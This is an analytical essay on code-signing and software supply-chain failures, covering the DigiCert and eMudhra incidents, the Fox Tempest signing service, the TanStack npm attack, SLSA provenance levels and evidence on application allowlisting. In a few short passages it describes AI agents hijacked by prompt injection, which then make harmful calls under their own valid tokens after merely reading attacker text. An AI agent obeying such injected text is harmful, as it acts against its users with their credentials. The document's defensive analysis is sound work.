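*DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) sets out the timeline from DigiCert's own incident report. On 2 April, attackers posing as a customer sent the support team a malicious file disguised as a screenshot and infected two analysts' computers. DigiCert found one infection the next day, dealt with it and concluded that the incident was over. The other computer had no endpoint security software to raise an alarm, and the investigators hadn't checked which staff computers had it. They found the second infection only after reopening the case on 14 April.

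From there the attackers reached DigiCert's support portal, where analysts could view an account as the customer saw it. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*, DigiCert had restricted this view so that analysts couldn't place orders or manage users, but the view still showed the initialization codes for approved certificates that the customer had not yet collected.

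SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* quotes DigiCert as saying that a code and an approved order were together "sufficient to obtain the resulting certificate". DigiCert checked the customer's identity before approving the order, but at collection its system relied on the code to show that the same customer had come back. DigiCert had left the code visible to support staff as if it were ordinary account information, even though anyone who read it could use it to collect the certificate for an approved order.

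The rule that publishers must keep their keys in tamper-resistant hardware didn't help either, because the rightful customer had not yet set up a key and the attackers could activate the certificate on their own hardware.

#### Outside reports and the number of certificates

Between 5 and 14 April, outsiders told DigiCert that its certificates were being used to sign malware, and DigiCert at first handled these as routine abuse reports. One of the outsiders was Expel, a security company that had been following the attackers for years. According to *Introducing CylindricalCanine* (Walton, 2026), Expel found it odd that the group had suddenly started using DigiCert certificates, and that some of them named companies that had held genuine DigiCert certificates before. An impostor would be unlikely to pick so many existing customers by chance.

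DigiCert revoked 60 certificates in all. It linked 27 to the attackers, 11 through outside reports and 16 through its own investigation. It revoked the other 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. Help Net Security reports that DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a researcher had persisted, since it might otherwise have missed the second computer.

Some later figures are higher, but they don't change the figures of 27 and 60 for the April incident. heise's *After malware attack* counted 61 certificates in DigiCert's published list and doesn't explain the small difference. The headline of Antipov (2026), *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* ("75 stolen DigiCert signatures and a trojan from 2008"), attributes all 75 to DigiCert, but the article's text gives 75 as the number of certificates the group had used since 2024. That figure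 comes from Expel's research and covers certificates from several CAs. The following month, Walton (2026), in *Reading the certificate leaves*, raised it to 77 and added 38 certificates that had signed a second kind of malware, for a total of 115.

DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of identifying it and finished by 17 April. It used hard revocation, which dated each revocation back to the day the certificate was issued. Backdating the revocation of the 27 certificates that the attackers took did not harm legitimate software, because the customers had never collected those certificates.

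Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* lists malware signed in the name of DigiFors, a German security company. While the certificate remained valid, an allowlist rule that trusted DigiFors as a publisher would have admitted that malware.

DigiCert has since hidden the codes from support staff viewing a customer's account. It has also required multi-factor authentication for administrative work, restricted the file types customers can send to support, and improved its logs.

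#### Weak keys at eMudhra

A CA can also lose control of its keys without a break-in. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reported that an outside researcher had obtained eight of the private keys that eMudhra, an Indian CA, used to issue certificates, six for websites and two for code signing. Anyone with either code-signing key could have issued certificates in any company's name.

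The cause was a fault in eMudhra's own software. According to The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026), a script used while setting up the keys in April 2025 cut each one to a single byte, leaving at most 255 possible values. The weak keys still made valid signatures. Two rounds of audits missed the problem, which lasted almost 18 months until the researcher reported it on 17 October 2026. Chrome blocked the six website certificates within two hours of the report, and eMudhra revoked all eight the next day.

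Browsers require CAs to record website certificates in public logs, so Chrome could also check the website keys for misuse. It found no certificates issued with the compromised keys. Code signing has no such requirement, so no one can check the other two this way.

eMudhra said on 19 October that eight more of its issuing keys were unaffected. In November it revoked the certificates for those as well, because it couldn't show that it had handled the keys properly. DigiCert had also declared its incident contained too early, and Microsoft had published the wrong explanation for its stolen key. In all three cases, anyone who relied on the company's early account would have underestimated what was still unknown or unsafe.

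### Fox Tempest, a signing service for criminals

A group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest sold signatures to other criminals, whereas the groups above stole keys or certificates for their own use. From at least May 2025, customers could upload malware to its website and get it back with a valid signature. From February 2026, it gave them access to ready-made virtual machines for signing malware.

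The signatures came from Microsoft's signing service, which issues certificates that last 72 hours. Because applicants must pass an identity check, Microsoft inferred that Fox Tempest "very likely used stolen identities" from the United States and Canada, but it doesn't say whose they were. If Microsoft is right, the check may have confirmed that each person or company existed without confirming that they were the one applying.

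Fox Tempest created more than 1,000 certificates and hundreds of accounts on Microsoft's cloud platform. One Fox Tempest customer, a group Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, used the service to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers and bought ads to lure people searching for the real installer. The fake installers gave the attackers remote access, and in some cases they then deployed ransomware.

Microsoft began tracking Fox Tempest in September 2025. In May 2026, its Digital Crimes Unit shut down the website and disrupted the infrastructure behind it, with help from the security company Resecurity. Microsoft also revoked over 1,000 certificates. By then, the service had operated for about a year, and it had obtained at least one certificate in February 2026, five months after Microsoft began tracking Fox Tempest.

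Fox Tempest's customers chose between plans at $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, and those who paid more moved up the queue. (The description of Microsoft's screenshot of the order form gives $7,500, $8,500 and $9,500.) *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise* (Barysevich, 2018) found black-market certificates priced from $299 to $1,599. These prices aren't directly comparable, because Fox Tempest was selling a signing service, not a certificate for the buyer to keep, and Microsoft doesn't say how much signing each plan included. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that identity checks have become harder to get past.

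Such a business may need stolen identity documents, and CAs keep many identity documents on file. *DigiCert Confirms Data Breach Exposing Customer Details and Sensitive Identity Documents* (Baran, 2026) reports another breach at DigiCert in November 2026, of an internal system that stored customers' contact details and identity documents.

### What a short lifetime limits

A 72-hour certificate is a good defence against a thief who copies a key. If a publisher receives a certificate on Monday morning and a thief copies its key on Tuesday, the thief can sign malware only until Thursday morning, and can't get a new certificate without access to the publisher's account. With a certificate that lasts the current maximum of 460 days, the thief could sign for more than a year if nobody noticed.

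An impostor who has opened an account under a stolen identity can request a new certificate every three days, about 122 times a year, and the service will treat each request as coming from a customer it has already checked. The impostor can continue until the issuer rechecks the identity and finds the fraud, or until somebody notices the malware. Shortening the certificates' lifetime only increases the number of requests, which software can make automatically.

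At three days each, Fox Tempest's 1,000 certificates provide about 3,000 days of signing, as much as six or seven certificates at the 460-day maximum. Comparing that total with DigiCert's 27 therefore doesn't show how much each attacker could sign.

What ends an attacker's access, if nobody notices it, depends on what the attacker holds:

| What the attacker holds | What ends the access | Example |
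|---|---|---|
| A copied login token | The token expires | Storm-0558 used one to enter Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 |
| The key that signs tokens | The issuer retires the key | Storm-0558 in 2023, with a key two years overdue for retirement |
| A certificate collected in a customer's name | The certificate expires | DigiCert |
| An account opened under a stolen identity | The issuer rechecks the identity and finds the fraud | Fox Tempest |

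A token that expires after an hour doesn't protect against someone who has the signing key, because they can sign new ones, so the key also needs to expire quickly.

Short lifetimes would still prevent some abuse. In his August post, Walton describes a certificate issued on 11 April 2024 that had been used to sign one criminal group's malware by 26 April. Almost a year later, two days before it expired, a different group used the same certificate. With a 72-hour certificate, the second group would have needed a new one. But Walton also found that criminal resellers applied to several CAs with the same company documents, so a new one might not have been hard to get.

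Short certificate lifetimes also make revocation less disruptive. Revoking a three-day certificate affects only the programs signed in those three days, so a CA has less reason to hesitate for fear of blocking an honest publisher's software. Revocation is still necessary. Without it, timestamped malware that Fox Tempest signed in February 2026 could have kept passing the check for years.

The same limits apply to the short-lived tokens that agents use. Someone who copies a token that expires in an hour can use it for at most an hour, but someone who controls the account behind the agent can keep obtaining new ones. In a prompt injection, the attacker needs neither the token nor the account, because the agent makes the harmful call with its own valid token and may be able to get another if that one has expired.

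## Incident reports: malicious software signed by its real publisher

In most of the incidents above, someone other than the named publisher signed the software, so a perfect check on the signer's identity would have stopped them. It would not have stopped the attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, discovered in December 2020. The attackers had broken into the company's build system, which turns source code into finished programs. According to the SLSA specification, they installed an implant there that added malicious behaviour during each build. SolarWinds then signed the results with its own key and sent them to customers as routine updates. The signature correctly showed that SolarWinds had signed the program and that nobody had changed it since, but the attackers had changed it before it was signed.

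A provenance attestation covers some of that earlier stage, because it records the source and the build process as well as the signer. The SLSA specification cites SolarWinds as one reason software needs such records. But in May 2026, attackers published malicious packages whose attestations were valid too.

### How TanStack's release job published malware

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Developers install them from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages appeared on npm, 84 in total. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces a detailed account that Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote the same day.

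TanStack had a modern release process. When a maintainer merged a change into the main version of the code, a release job started on a machine run by GitHub, which hosts the project. The job could obtain a short-lived token proving which job it was and which project it belonged to. npm accepted new packages from anyone presenting that token, so TanStack did not need to store a publishing password that someone might steal. The job could also use the token to get a certificate for signing provenance attestations.

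The attacker therefore had to get code running inside the release job, and did so without any maintainer approving it:

1. On the morning of 11 May, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone on GitHub can. The project's ordinary tests waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came. Another automated job, which measured the size of the software, used a setting that skips approval, so it ran the attacker's code straight away.
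2. That code put altered files into a cache, a store of components that GitHub keeps so that later jobs don't have to download them again. The size check and the release job shared the cache.
3. At 11:31 the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, but the altered files stayed in the cache.
4. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix. The release job started, loaded the altered files and ran them. The attacker's code took the identity token from the machine's memory and uploaded malicious packages directly to npm.

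A second harmless merge, about a minute after the first, set off another release job and produced the second set of packages.

Whoever wrote the size check anticipated that outsiders' code might be hostile and tried to give it read-only permissions, but these didn't cover the cache, which GitHub's software writes to with a separate credential. TanStack's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (OSV, 2026), confirms that the attacker published through the project's legitimate identity without changing the release job's instructions.

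### Detection and spread

An outside researcher reported the malware publicly at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. (Linsley also writes "within 20 minutes", and credits the discovery to two different people.) The report described a suspicious entry in the packages' lists of dependencies, so the researcher detected the malware from the packages' contents. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases.

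The maintainers responded at about 20:00. By about 21:00 they had checked all 295 TanStack packages, and by 21:30 they had found the attacker's route and cleared the caches. Removing the malware took longer because npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. For most of the malicious versions, TanStack could only mark them as unsafe and ask npm's staff to remove them. According to Linsley, this meant people could still install them for hours longer.

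Anyone who installed an affected version also ran a program that searched the computer for credentials, including cloud keys and GitHub and npm tokens. The program then republished other packages that the victim maintained, with the same malware added. According to SLSA's analysis, the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. The attackers called their campaign Mini Shai-Hulud, and the security company Socket says it had been running since 29 April. Heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that Socket suspects a group named TeamPCP.

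Half an hour was long enough for the malware to do serious damage at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records that the malware first ran on Grafana's build machines at 19:21, less than 90 seconds after the first upload. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken, but missed one. Three days later an attacker used that credential to copy all of the company's code repositories, and then demanded a ransom. Grafana refused to pay, and found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' production systems.

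The malware also reached the computers of two OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that these employees had access to repositories containing the signing certificates for its apps. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to sign malware, but it replaced them all. It planned to wait until 12 June, a month after its announcement, to revoke the old macOS certificate, because revocation could block new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. In the meantime, it arranged for new apps signed with the old certificate to be denied notarization, a separate approval that macOS expects an app to have.

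Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported on another npm worm that August. The two billion figure counts the affected packages' usual monthly installs, not installs of malicious versions. According to the software company Harness, some of the ChainDrop packages had valid provenance because the authorized build system had produced them. The malware also monitored a stolen GitHub token and could run a command chosen by the attacker when the token stopped working. Harness therefore advised victims to remove the monitor before revoking any credentials.

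On 28 August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions of a package, all with valid provenance. These cases show that the TanStack attack was not isolated, but not what share of malicious packages have valid attestations.

### The dispute over SLSA levels

According to the SLSA project, the TanStack packages' attestations were genuine, but the system behind them reached only SLSA Build Level 2. The project was responding to several reports that the packages had met Level 3, the highest level the framework currently gives a build. If those reports were right, the attack had defeated the strongest protection the framework offers. They included Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, which attributed the statement to the security company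 StepSecurity.

SLSA's *Build* defines the levels by what the build service does. Level 0 means that there are no guarantees.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record shows how the package was built | Against mistakes; the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

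Level 2 is useful against an impostor. Suppose someone uploads a package under the name of a company's internal software, hoping the company's computers will install it by mistake. The impostor can't produce a Level 2 record naming the company's source repository, so a computer that requires one will refuse the package. The TanStack attacker, however, worked inside the real project's release job, so an accurate record would still name the real repository.

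At Level 3, the SLSA specification explicitly forbids the conditions that the attacker exploited. One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, and build steps must not have access to the service's signing secrets. These rules apply even between two builds of the same project. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* also describes its attestations as providing only Level 2 by themselves. The SLSA project has much better evidence for its position on which level the packages met.

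The confusion is understandable, because a valid signature doesn't establish the level. The attestation identifies the build service, but anyone relying on the attestation has to find out separately how well that service isolates its builds.

SLSA also argues that a build service meeting Level 3 would have blocked this attack. That is plausible, because an attacker who could not alter the release job's cache could not have used it to deliver the malicious files. But the project is defending its own standard, and the protection depends largely on how a publisher reaches Level 3. On GitHub, publishers usually do this by handing the build to a reusable workflow, which is a shared, vetted set of instructions. GitHub says this can isolate the build, but a reusable workflow that loaded files from the same cache would presumably have been vulnerable too. SLSA acknowledges that this approach transfers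 trust to whoever controls the shared instructions.

### What an accurate attestation leaves out

Both sides agree on the more basic limit, that provenance does not show whether a build is malicious. Although StepSecurity assigned the packages to Level 3, it said that provenance identifies the pipeline that produced a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". The SLSA specification says that Level 3 only ensures that a well-intentioned build runs securely.

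The TanStack attestations correctly named the build service, the project's repository and its release job. But the maintainers had not meant to release these versions, and each malicious package included a file of about 2.3 MB that the attacker had added and that did not come from the project's source code. A developer might easily have inferred otherwise on both points from the attestations. npm's documentation warns that provenance does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code.

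Level 3 would not remove this limit. The conference talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* proposes a practical test for the level, whether an attacker who has fully taken over a build job can still produce a trusted attestation. TanStack's system fails that test. Even a Level 3 system passes it only in the sense that the attacker can't falsify the record. Suppose a library uses a component whose author turns malicious. The release job fetches the new version and includes it in the library, and the build service signs an accurate record of the process, but users still receive malware. SLSA grades each build separately from the builds of its components. It also doesn't assess whether a project has configured its automated jobs safely, so no SLSA level covers the setting that first let the TanStack attacker in.

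Users can check more than the signature, but several of the obvious additions would not have exposed the TanStack packages.

| Check | What it would have found |
|---|---|
| Is the attestation's signature valid? | Yes |
| Does it name the expected repository, release job and build service? | Yes |
| Did the source code go through the project's review process? | Nothing about the attack, because the attacker's change never entered the main source code |
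| Does an independent build from the same source give the same package? | No, provided that the build is reproducible |
| Did the release run succeed? | No |

SLSA recommends complementing provenance with an independent build, in which someone else builds the same source on separate machines and compares the results. A rebuild without the altered cache would have lacked the attacker's file, and the same method could in principle have revealed the code added to SolarWinds' software. The SLSA specification describes the method's limits. Some software doesn't build identically each time, and publishers of closed-source software may be unwilling to share their code with outside builders. A malicious component would also appear in both builds if both fetched the same version of it.

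TanStack had authorized its entire release job to publish. Linsley noted that nobody reviewed individual releases, and that "any code path in the workflow" could obtain a publishing token. AI agents often hold their permissions in the same way, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection also acts under its real identity. Hijacking an agent may be easier than attacking TanStack was, since an attacker can sometimes do it by getting the agent to read some text, without running any code on its machine.

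### Packages from failed release runs

TanStack's release job was supposed to publish the software only if its tests passed. The attacker's files broke the tests, so on both runs the job skipped its publishing step and failed. But the attacker's code had uploaded the packages to npm itself. Packages appeared there 8 seconds before GitHub marked the first run as failed and 6 seconds before it marked the second as failed.

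A new release from a failed release run is suspicious whatever the package contains. But npm had received a valid token for the right job, and standard tools for checking provenance don't look at how the run ended. According to SLSA, monitoring for such releases would have detected the attack within minutes and could have shortened exposure by hours. Detection within minutes seems right, but a saving of hours looks optimistic because the outside researcher needed only half an hour, and much of the later delay came from getting the packages removed.

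Even an immediate alert might not have helped Grafana, where the malware ran at most 72 seconds after GitHub marked the first run as failed. To protect Grafana, npm would have had to hold new packages until the run finished or check which step of the job was uploading them. The tests had failed before the upload, so no upload should have been possible. Linsley suggested checking for packages uploaded from unexpected steps.

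Linsley also counted the broken tests as luck. A more careful attacker would have left them working, so the release run would have succeeded and its outcome would have given no warning.

Waiting before installing new versions depends less on the attacker making that mistake. When the attack happened, OpenAI was introducing a setting that makes its package software ignore any version below a minimum age, along with tools to check the provenance of new packages. The two infected computers hadn't yet received the new configuration, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The provenance check alone would probably have let the packages through, since their attestations were valid. A one-day minimum age would have kept them out until well after the public warning. It would also delay urgent security fixes by a day unless someone made an exception, and it protects users only if somebody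 else discovers the malware while they wait.

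## Field evidence on application allowlisting

An allowlist should stop much of the malware described so far, because most organisations would have had no reason to approve it. There is little direct evidence of how much malware allowlists stop in practice. The best-known figure comes from the Australian government, and it covers allowlisting combined with three other defences.

### The Australian estimate

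The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, first published a ranked list of defences in 2010. The directorate drew on break-ins it had handled at Australian government agencies and on its own security tests. A common attack began with an email written to persuade a particular person to open an attachment or follow a link.

*Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2011), from Australia's Defence Signals Directorate (now the Australian Signals Directorate), ranks 35 defences. Prompt security updates for applications and for operating systems take the first two places, limiting the number of administrator accounts is third, and allowlisting is fourth. The agency estimated that these four together would have prevented at least 70% of the intrusions it handled in 2009 and at least 85% of those in 2010.

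The Defence Signals Directorate's 2012 edition of the list moved allowlisting to first place. It repeated the 85% figure for intrusions in 2011 and added that the attackers in those cases had used "unsophisticated techniques". The Australian Signals Directorate's 2014 edition kept the ranking and the figure but no longer tied the figure to a year. By 2017, according to iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies*, the agency claimed that its controls countered over 85% of the techniques used in targeted intrusions. This is different from a percentage of intrusions, since attackers may use one technique in hundreds of intrusions and another only once.

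None of these figures shows what allowlisting does by itself. Suppose the agency handled 100 intrusions and the four defences together would have stopped 85. Both of the following would fit:

| Defences in place | Intrusions stopped, case A | Intrusions stopped, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlisting only | 80 | 20 |
| The other three only | 40 | 84 |
| All four | 85 | 85 |

Adding allowlisting to the other three stops 45 more intrusions in case A and one more in case B. The lists don't include the breakdown needed to distinguish these cases. Allowlisting's move from fourth place to first doesn't distinguish them either, because the combined figure stayed at 85% when the ranking changed.

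The estimate is also a judgement about what would have happened if agencies had set up all four defences properly, and it assumes that the attackers wouldn't have switched to another method. It covers only detected intrusions and counts each one equally, although the remaining 15% may include the most skilled attackers and the worst damage.

One possible example is the 2019 attack on the Australian parliament's network, which the government attributed to a foreign state. iTnews' *Parliament's 'unique' IT needs blamed for ASD Essential Eight shortfall* reports that the department running the network said it had all four defences in place at the time. That was the department's own assessment, and in 2026 the Australian National Audit Office found limited evidence behind some of the department's earlier security self-assessments.

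### How many agencies meet the standard

In 2017, the Australian Signals Directorate expanded the four defences to eight, now called the Essential Eight. The directorate grades each defence from Level 0 to Level 3, and an agency's overall level is that of its weakest defence. Since July 2022, government policy has required departments and similar bodies to reach Level 2, but has only encouraged government companies and some other bodies to do so.

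The latest figures are in the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025):

| Share of agencies at Level 2 or higher | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| All eight defences | 25% | 15% | 22% |

The fall in 2024 came after the directorate made Level 2 harder to reach in November 2023. To meet that level, agencies now had to review their rules every year and block a list of legitimate programs that attackers often misuse, which had previously been a Level 3 requirement. An agency could therefore drop below Level 2 while keeping the same allowlist, so the fall doesn't mean that agencies abandoned theirs. Its size suggests that many agencies had a list of approved programs but weren't meeting one or both of the new requirements.

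These figures come from a survey in which 180 agencies assessed themselves. Agencies could also count alternative protections they considered equivalent. In the same survey, 59% said old technology had hindered their work on the Essential Eight.

Auditors have often found less protection than agencies reported. In 2014, the Australian National Audit Office found that none of seven agencies had all four of the original defences in place. In 2016, it found that two of four other agencies did. It then returned to three of the first seven and found that only the Department of Human Services had effective allowlisting. The immigration department had departed from its allowlisting plan, and the tax office wrote its plan during the audit. Both had reported meeting three of the four requirements, but the auditors found that the tax office met two and the immigration department met one.

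A later audit by the Australian National Audit Office covered the Treasury, the National Archives and Geoscience Australia. According to iTnews' *Geoscience Australia 'highly exposed' to cyber attack*, Geoscience Australia had not applied allowlisting across its systems. The National Archives had applied it to desktop computers but not to servers, because of a misunderstanding. InnovationAus reports that the prime minister's department claimed to have fully implemented all four defences in 2018–19, but that auditors found the claim inaccurate.

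A favourable audit may not show that an allowlist works. The 2016 audit reported that all four agencies had allowlisting on their desktops. In iTnews' *The ANAO's application whitelisting audit is murky*, security consultant Tony Campbell objected that the auditors had not explained how the agencies set it up. A list based on folder rules counts as allowlisting even if ordinary users can write to some of the approved folders. Campbell wanted the auditors to publish the design and have someone try to break in.

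The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) is consulting on a broader series of guidance, and iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reports that the series will replace the Essential Eight. Chris Horlyck, a senior official at the directorate, acknowledged that the shifting requirements had made some organisations look as if they were getting worse when they weren't. He also said AI agents might get their own chapter, because prompt injection and managing agents' identities differ enough from the problems that conventional controls address.

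### How often attackers use approved programs

Survey figures on adoption leave open how much gets past a list that is working properly. The main worry is living off the land.

*Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2021) measured how often malware uses built-in Windows programs and signed administration tools. The researchers collected 31,805,549 Windows files, including 740,679 harmless programs for comparison. For about half of all the files, VirusTotal had a report of what the file did when run in a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing. The researchers searched these reports for built-in programs and signed tools that the file had started, removed false matches, and counted each file that had used at least one.

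On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware did so, ranging from 5.42% to 12.72% across the collections. The rate was 26.26% in malware from advanced hacking groups, many of them linked to governments, although that collection was much smaller, with 7,668 reports. The rate among the harmless programs was 2.05%.

The malware rates are probably too low, because some malware detects that it is in a sandbox and does nothing suspicious. The study also left out attackers who break into a computer and type commands themselves, which is a common way to live off the land.

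The much higher figure of 84% comes from Bitdefender, which sells security software. *Study finds 84% of severe cyber incidents use LOTL methods* (Watson, 2025) reports that Bitdefender analysed 700,000 security incidents among its customers. Of the incidents it rated as highly severe, 84% involved programs used for living off the land. Separate data from Bitdefender's monitoring service gave 85%.

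The two studies counted different things. Barr-Smith and colleagues counted individual files, most of them common malware, each running by itself in a sandbox. Bitdefender counted whole incidents, searched the full chain of commands in each, and reported only on the most serious cases. Bitdefender wrote in The Hacker News (2025) that most modern attacks involve people working their way through a network by hand, which the earlier study excluded.

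Counting whole incidents can raise the figure a great deal. If an attack had 20 separate steps, each with a 9.41% chance of involving one of these programs, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0941)²⁰ ≈ 0.86

Real attacks don't consist of 20 independent steps, so this doesn't explain Bitdefender's result, but it shows that the two percentages needn't conflict.

Bitdefender's figure should also be compared with normal use. PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands and scripts, was active on 73% of the computers in Bitdefender's data, often because another program had started it in the background. Finding it in an attack is therefore not surprising. Bitdefender also has a commercial interest, because it did the research while developing a product that restricts how people can use these programs.

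Still, attackers seem to choose approved programs deliberately. Watson quotes the leader of the ransomware group BlackBasta: "If we use standard utilities, we won't be detected."

Neither study shows how many attacks would have got past an allowlist. For example, an attacker might use a Windows tool to explore the network and then install ransomware that isn't on the list. That attack would count towards the 84%, even though an allowlist could have stopped the ransomware.

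### Why approving a program isn't enough

An allowlist controls which programs can start. Many programs then do whatever their input tells them to, and the harm can lie entirely in that input. The main kinds of misuse are these:

| Approved software | Normal use | Misuse | What approving it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script interpreters and script hosts | Automating routine work | Running an attacker's script | The script, or commands typed directly |
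| Programs that load software libraries | Starting parts of other programs | Loading an attacker's library | The library |
| Compilers and build tools | Turning source code into programs | Building malware on the victim's computer | The source code |
| Administration tools | Changing settings and managing backups | Disabling defences or deleting backups | Which setting or backup, and why |
| Signed drivers with a security flaw | Operating hardware | Using the flaw to take control of the computer | The instructions sent to the driver |

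A more complete allowlist can deal with some of these. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says application control should cover scripts, libraries, installers and drivers as well as ordinary programs. An approved script host then can't run an unlisted script file, and newly compiled malware is blocked because it is an unlisted program.

Allowlisting doesn't help when the attacker needs no new file. Barr-Smith and colleagues ran samples of the Gandcrab ransomware and saw it use two Windows tools to delete the computer's backup copies, which victims could have used to recover their files. Those tools are partly meant for deleting backup copies, and an administrator might use them that way to free disk space. As with the email in the earlier example, the same action can be routine or damaging.

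Misuse of this kind usually relies on a program's standard function rather than on a flaw that Microsoft could fix. Barr-Smith and colleagues found that the malware relied on a side effect in less than 2% of the cases they measured, so removing the side effects would leave nearly all the misuse possible.

The researchers tested whether ten popular antivirus products would catch what the allowlist lets through. They used six Windows programs to start code that gave them remote control of the computer, and the products stopped 4 of the 60 attempts. The researchers told the companies and repeated the tests nine months later, when the products stopped 25. They then changed the code in those 25 but started it in the same way, and 19 got through. Many of the companies had apparently learned to recognise the particular code rather than the way it was started.

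Some companies told the researchers that stricter detection would cause too many false alarms, and the study's figures support them. Suppose one program in 1,000 is malicious, and a security product raises an alarm whenever a program uses one of these Windows tools. Out of 100,000 programs, it would flag about 9 of the 100 malicious ones and about 2,050 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or more than 200 false alarms for each real one. A useful product would have to look at what the tool was doing. That could help because the researchers found that malware used the tools more often than harmless programs did to gather information about the computer or to make sure that it would run again later.

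#### Signed drivers

Stuxnet's makers needed stolen keys to sign their malicious drivers. A simpler method is to install an old signed driver from a legitimate manufacturer on the victim's computer and exploit a security flaw in it. Barr-Smith and colleagues cite as examples the RobbinHood ransomware and several programs that attackers used to destroy data on Saudi Arabian computers. They describe the method as rarer than the misuse of built-in Windows programs.

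In these cases, the signature is genuine and the manufacturer meant to release the driver, so a publisher rule would allow it unless the rule also required a version without the flaw.

#### Blocklists

Because of these problems, the Australian guidance combines an allowlist with two blocklists that Microsoft maintains. One lists legitimate programs that attackers can use to get around application control, and the other lists vulnerable drivers. A program can run only if it is on the allowlist and not on either blocklist. The directorate made the first blocklist a Level 2 requirement because attackers were increasingly using legitimate tools already on their targets' systems.

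A blocklist brings back a weakness of antivirus software, since somebody has to discover a problem before the list can block it. During their study, Barr-Smith and colleagues added two Windows programs to a public catalogue of misusable software. They documented a way to make one of them, the network settings tool Netsh, load malicious libraries. Bitdefender later found Netsh in a third of the severe attacks it studied, although its figures don't show how many attackers used it that way.

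Organisations also can't block the programs they depend on. In Bitdefender's data, 96% of organisations made legitimate use of PowerShell, and Bitdefender warned that disabling even tools that look outdated could cause unexpected disruption. Its product instead tries to allow or block particular actions within a program, based on what is normal for that user and computer. This comes closer to judging the harm, but Bitdefender's attack figures don't measure how well the product does it.

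### A test on paper

*Every Microsoft DfE 2025 Attack Campaign Blocked* (Oppalfens, 2026) concludes that a complete allowlist would have stopped almost all the attacks it assessed. Oppalfens, who works for the allowlisting company AppControl.AI, reviewed the 231 threat reports that Microsoft published for users of its security software in 2025. After excluding reports that did not involve running code on Windows computers or gave too little detail, Oppalfens judged from the descriptions in the remaining 100 whether Windows allowlisting would have stopped each attack.

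| What the allowlist covers | Threats that get through on workstations, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Programs, libraries and scripts | 0 |
| Programs and libraries | 11 |
| Programs and scripts | 11 |
| Programs only | 22 |

On servers, six threats would have got past even the complete list. In each, the attacker exploited a flaw in an approved server program already running with high privileges, so the malicious code could run inside it.

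Nobody ran the attacks against a real allowlist, so the result depends on one person's reading of the reports and on the assumption that the list had no mistakes. The attackers may also not have faced an allowlist, and might have acted differently if they had. Oppalfens left out reports that didn't involve running code, so the result doesn't cover attacks that an allowlist cannot stop, such as logging in to an online mailbox with a stolen password.

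The comparison between partial and complete lists is more useful than the perfect score, because every row depends on the same judgements. It suggests that organisations lose much of the benefit if they allowlist programs but not scripts and libraries. It also supports the view that many attackers who live off the land still eventually need to run code of their own, which Bitdefender's 84% can obscure.

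### Short lists and long ones

An allowlist works well only if it is maintained. In its 2011, 2012 and 2014 rankings, the Australian agency rated allowlisting high in initial cost and medium in both maintenance cost and user resistance. It rated ordinary antivirus software low on all three. Campbell describes seeing an allowlist block essential parts of Windows after a routine update, which stopped the affected systems from working.

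How much work an allowlist takes depends largely on what the computer is used for. A shop chain might have 1,000 identical tills, each running the same 30 programs. If the supplier updates every program once a month, the chain has to approve 360 new files a year, and it can test each one before any till receives it. Nobody needs to install anything else on a till or run scripts on it by hand, so the administrator can use hash rules, the strictest kind, and remove most of the tools that attackers often misuse.

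At the other extreme, a software developer who compiles a program 20 times a day produces about 4,600 new files in a working year, and nobody can list their hashes in advance. The developer also needs compilers and script interpreters, which can run almost anything. According to Watson, Bitdefender found that attackers misuse some developer tools partly because security monitoring tends to focus on better-known administration tools.

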